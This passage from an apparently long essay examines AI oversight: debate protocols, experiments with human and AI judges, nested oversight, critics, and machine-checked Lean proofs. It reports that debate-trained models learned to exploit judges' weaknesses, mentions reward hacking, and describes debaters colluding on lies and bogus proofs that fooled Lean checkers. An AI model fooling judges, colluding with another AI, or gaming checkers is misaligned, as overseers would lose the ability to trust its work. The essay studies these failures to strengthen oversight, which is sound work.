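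Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this game rewards honesty under two main assumptions. One is that an honest prover can correctly answer every smaller claim that comes up. The other is that her argument is stable, meaning that if each smaller answer has a chance of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a chance of at most ρ × ε of changing. ρ measures how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the smaller answers. Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those 40 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, which gives a ρ of 4. An argument that fails if any one of its twenty steps fails has a ρ of 20.

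Delicate arguments take a lot of computing to debate. An honest prover can count on an average reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the debaters break claims down. If d is 3, that is 1/256 for the drug studies but 1/160,000 for the twenty-step argument. Bob's errors must be smaller than this reward, or Alice might gain as much by exploiting them as by being honest. The computing he has to do grows with the inverse square of the error allowed.

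An honest prover that can't find a stable argument will lose even when its claim is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because a dishonest prover will still lose on average. An overseer using their method would reject some good changes in order to approve fewer bad ones.

The paper's original proof contained an error in its definition of stability. Three of the authors found and corrected it, and the July 2026 version has the corrected theorem. Anyone who had accepted the original theorem on the authors' word was relying on a proof that didn't work.

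### Experiments with human and AI judges

In 2024, Khan and others found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could see. Making the debaters more persuasive helped the judges further. Kenton and others found that year that when judges had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently do better than having them answer alone. The difference suggests that some of the earlier gain came from debaters quoting evidence the judges lacked.

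In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested judges who could see everything. A model wrote a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic said whether the solution was right, and a weaker model judged it. For comparison, other judges heard only the first model defend its solution. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, so a judge who approved everything would do badly.

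| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less when it had a critic. Elasky and colleagues describe these judges as treating the critic's disagreement as testimony instead of a claim to verify. With only five pairs, they can't separate this explanation from general differences in ability. But the explanation fits the evidential view well, since a critic helps most when the judge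 checks its claims.

A single criticism provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. The narrowing process that the theory relies on therefore contributed little on these tasks. It may matter more when the judge can't see or test the whole solution, or when developers use debate for training.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked non-experts to choose between two statements about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they saw a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three short turns each. In a separate group, which heard one model defend one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance.

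The debate clearly helped, but about 42% of the judges still chose wrongly after hearing both sides, when random guessing would have been wrong half the time. Carro and colleagues report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. But that increase wasn't statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that a judge who learns the truth about one question will be right about related ones.

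Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall may have been due to chance. Larger panels of AI judges were no more accurate. When the judges on a panel were all alike and discussed the question, those in a correct minority abandoned their answers more often than those in a mistaken minority corrected theirs.

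Carro and colleagues also describe recent attempts to train models through debate. In one, the models became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses, much as the human simulator in the diamond example would. In another, debate training reduced reward hacking compared with training on an AI judge's ratings alone. Debate training seems to make models both more truthful and better at fooling judges, but nobody yet knows which effect is stronger in very capable systems.

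### Can a chain of reports be stronger than its links?

Recursive schemes use AI systems for more of the judging. One such scheme is amplification, which Irving and colleagues consider closely related to debate. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, an AI system answers them, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train the system on the combined answer so that it can help with harder questions. The person relies on every answer that goes into the result.

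*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) examines nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one. It measures ability with Elo ratings, as in chess, and tests overseers in four games, including debate and finding hidden flaws in code. Elasky and colleagues report that debate had the highest success rate in nested oversight for a given rating gap. In all four games, though, oversight worked less well as the overseen system grew stronger.

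Adding steps makes each gap in ability smaller but creates more places where oversight can fail. Suppose overseeing across a large gap in one step works 30% of the time. If two smaller steps each work 60% of the time, both will work 36% of the time. Three steps at 75% each give 42%, but four at 80% give 41%. Engels works out the best number of steps for different conditions.

Such a chain is less reliable than any of its links, like the approval that depended on twenty accurate reports. But a second AI system can make a report more dependable if a false report has to get past it. For example, the 30% agent from the evidential section reviews 1,000 changes and reports 891 sound ones and 30 faulty ones as fine. Suppose a critic finds the faults in half of those 30 and shows the overseer where to look. Then 15 faulty changes get through, and the chance that an approved change is sound rises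 from 96.7% to 98.3%.

An overseer doesn't have to trust an AI critic's objections, because she can examine each one and dismiss it if she doesn't find the fault it describes. She can't check a lack of objections in the same way. It should reassure her only if the critic would probably have detected a fault and had an incentive to report it. A judge who believes the winner of a debate likewise assumes that the loser would have produced a better objection if there had been one.

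Developers must take care not to remove the critic's reason to object. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but feared that the debaters might then support each other's lies. Opposed rewards prevent this only as long as each system actually gains when the other loses.

### The novice and the two experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. The novice could try to settle the question itself or find out which expert is more reliable. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* observes that Goldman and his successors chose the second approach, since a novice is badly placed to settle what experts dispute.

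Goldman suggests five kinds of evidence for deciding which expert to trust: the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree, what people qualified to assess the experts think of them, their interests and biases, and their track records. The last three hardly help in a typical AI debate. The debaters are often copies of one model, so they have the same qualifications and track record, and both have the same incentive to win. The judge must therefore rely mostly on their arguments.

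Debate therefore depends on the approach that Goldman's successors thought hopeless, but it is meant to make the question small enough for a novice judge to settle. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. One debater, Alice, says the first mistake is the statement that a certain "free functor" is unique. Both debaters accept that it is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. The judge may not know what a functor is, but she can see that the disputed statement follows from these points and that Alice is wrong. Alice can't then attack another step, because she has claimed that this was the *first* mistake.

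Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this, and readers probably should. A statement can seem to follow logically even though it uses a word in two senses, and the judge needs Bob or Alice to point this out. Many expert disagreements also don't come down to a single inference. Whether the payment system's design will be easy to maintain depends on many small considerations, and a judge who hears about only one may learn nothing useful.

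Goldman argued that counting the experts on each side often misleads, because many of them may be repeating one source. In *When experts disagree*, David Coady (not the Tony Coady mentioned earlier) agrees that counting experts is often a bad idea. But he rejects the principle behind Goldman's argument, which is roughly that agreement adds nothing unless the experts are independent. He seems to have a point, because an expert who follows others still gives a novice some evidence if he is good at choosing whom to follow. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) finds that panels of AI judges, like the agreeing chatbots discussed earlier, help less when their errors overlap.

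A judge who can't follow the subject can learn who is right if the debaters reduce their dispute to a point that she can check and that settles it. If they don't, she is in much the same position as the people in Carro's experiment, who had two fluent accounts and few ways to choose between them.

### Proofs that a machine checks

In mathematics, people can now accept a result without relying on the author's word. A proof assistant such as Lean lets authors write proofs in enough detail for a program to check every step. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents spent eleven days writing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The proof is about 13 million lines long, far more than anyone will read. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* states that people wrote no mathematics and no Lean code except the single line that expresses the theorem.

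Any mathematician with enough computing power can repeat the check, whereas outsiders can't examine evidence that embedded evaluators have had to redact. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human project to write the same proof, compiled the code himself and looked for cheating. An AI agent searched for lines that were neither definitions nor proofs, and he inspected the roughly 100 it found. He relied on the agent not to miss any, but his other checks didn't depend on it.

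The checker does have to be trustworthy. Lean relies on a small program called the kernel to check proofs, and Lean (2026), the project behind the language, encourages people to write independent versions so that disagreements between them expose bugs. In July 2026, Lean's release notes (2026) disclosed a bug that could make the kernel accept a proof of anything. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576* reports that a false proof about the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers, passed both the official kernel and a slightly old version of the main independent checker. The two programs had unrelated bugs, and the proof exploited both.

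A proof's assumptions also need checking. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a very short bogus proof that Lean marked as correct. The proof exploited a difference between Lean's definition of an operation and what the compiled program did. A list of its assumptions revealed the trick, because it included an extra one that amounted to trusting the compiler. Anthropic's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and two outside checkers accepted it.

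Because of these faults, *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* bets that within a year a false machine-checked proof will survive scrutiny by both people and AI systems. That could well happen, but deliberately fooling several checkers would be much harder than it is for an agent to write "All tests pass".

Finally, the theorem has to state what people think it states. Fermat's is easy to read. It states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that a program also confirmed that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library.

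Checking that the formal statement matches the intended theorem is harder for the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem lists 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of agents to write a Lean proof of about 43 million lines in 24 days. If the Lean definition of one of the listed groups or families were wrong, the agents might have correctly proved a different theorem.

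About a hundred mathematicians wrote the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which took up roughly 15,000 pages, and they had to rely heavily on one another. Remmert and Waldecker's *Big mathematics* treats the role of trust and consensus as a major theme of the proof's history. Axiom found 34 notable places where the published record needed correction or a different treatment. In one of them, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues had to replace a faulty argument for an important intermediate result (*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*). Trusting one another had led the mathematicians to a true theorem, but they had also accepted some faulty arguments.

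The overseer could use the same method for part of her problem by asking the agent to prove that the refunds on a split payment always add up to what the customer paid. A valid proof would settle this for every amount it covered, no matter who wrote it or why. But if the statement covered only currencies with cents, she would learn nothing from it about refunds in yen. She also couldn't ask for a proof that the agent did nothing harmful, because nobody knows how to state that precisely enough for a machine to check.

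### What the four views make of a judge's verdict

On the assurance view, the judge in a debate hasn't received anyone's word. A debating model is in a similar position to a barrister, who argues that a client is innocent without personally vouching for it. Debate does reproduce one useful part of assurance, because the opponent challenges the speaker, who has to give grounds. But the judge can't hold the winner responsible if the winning claim turns out false. A human judge can vouch for what she checked, such as which version of a library the payment system uses, but not for the whole change.

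A reliabilist would ask how often such verdicts are right. The 57.6% accuracy in Carro's experiment is too low to justify a belief based on those debates. But a judge might be right nearly every time a debate ends in a fact she can look up, and not much better than chance when it ends with one side sounding more convincing. A reliabilist has good reason to treat these as different processes, and it would be a mistake to average their accuracy.

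On the modal safety view, a correct verdict isn't knowledge if the judge would have decided differently had the debaters swapped places or worded their arguments another way. An overseer can test for this by rerunning the debate with those details changed, but a verdict that stays the same may still be wrong, just as a model can repeat a wrong answer. A judge who checks the deciding fact herself is in a better position to know, provided the debaters were right that it settles the question.

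On the evidential view, an overseer should change her confidence after a verdict only as much as the judge's accuracy warrants. Suppose 90% of the agent's changes are sound, and a judge is right 57.6% of the time about sound and faulty changes alike. By Bayes' rule, if the judge calls a change sound, the probability that it is sound rises from 90% to about 92%. If the judge calls it faulty, the probability falls to about 87%, so she should still think the change is probably sound, though 87% may be too low for her to approve it. If the critic had also given her a test that made the new code refund the wrong amount, she could run it herself and would not need to rely on the judge's accuracy.
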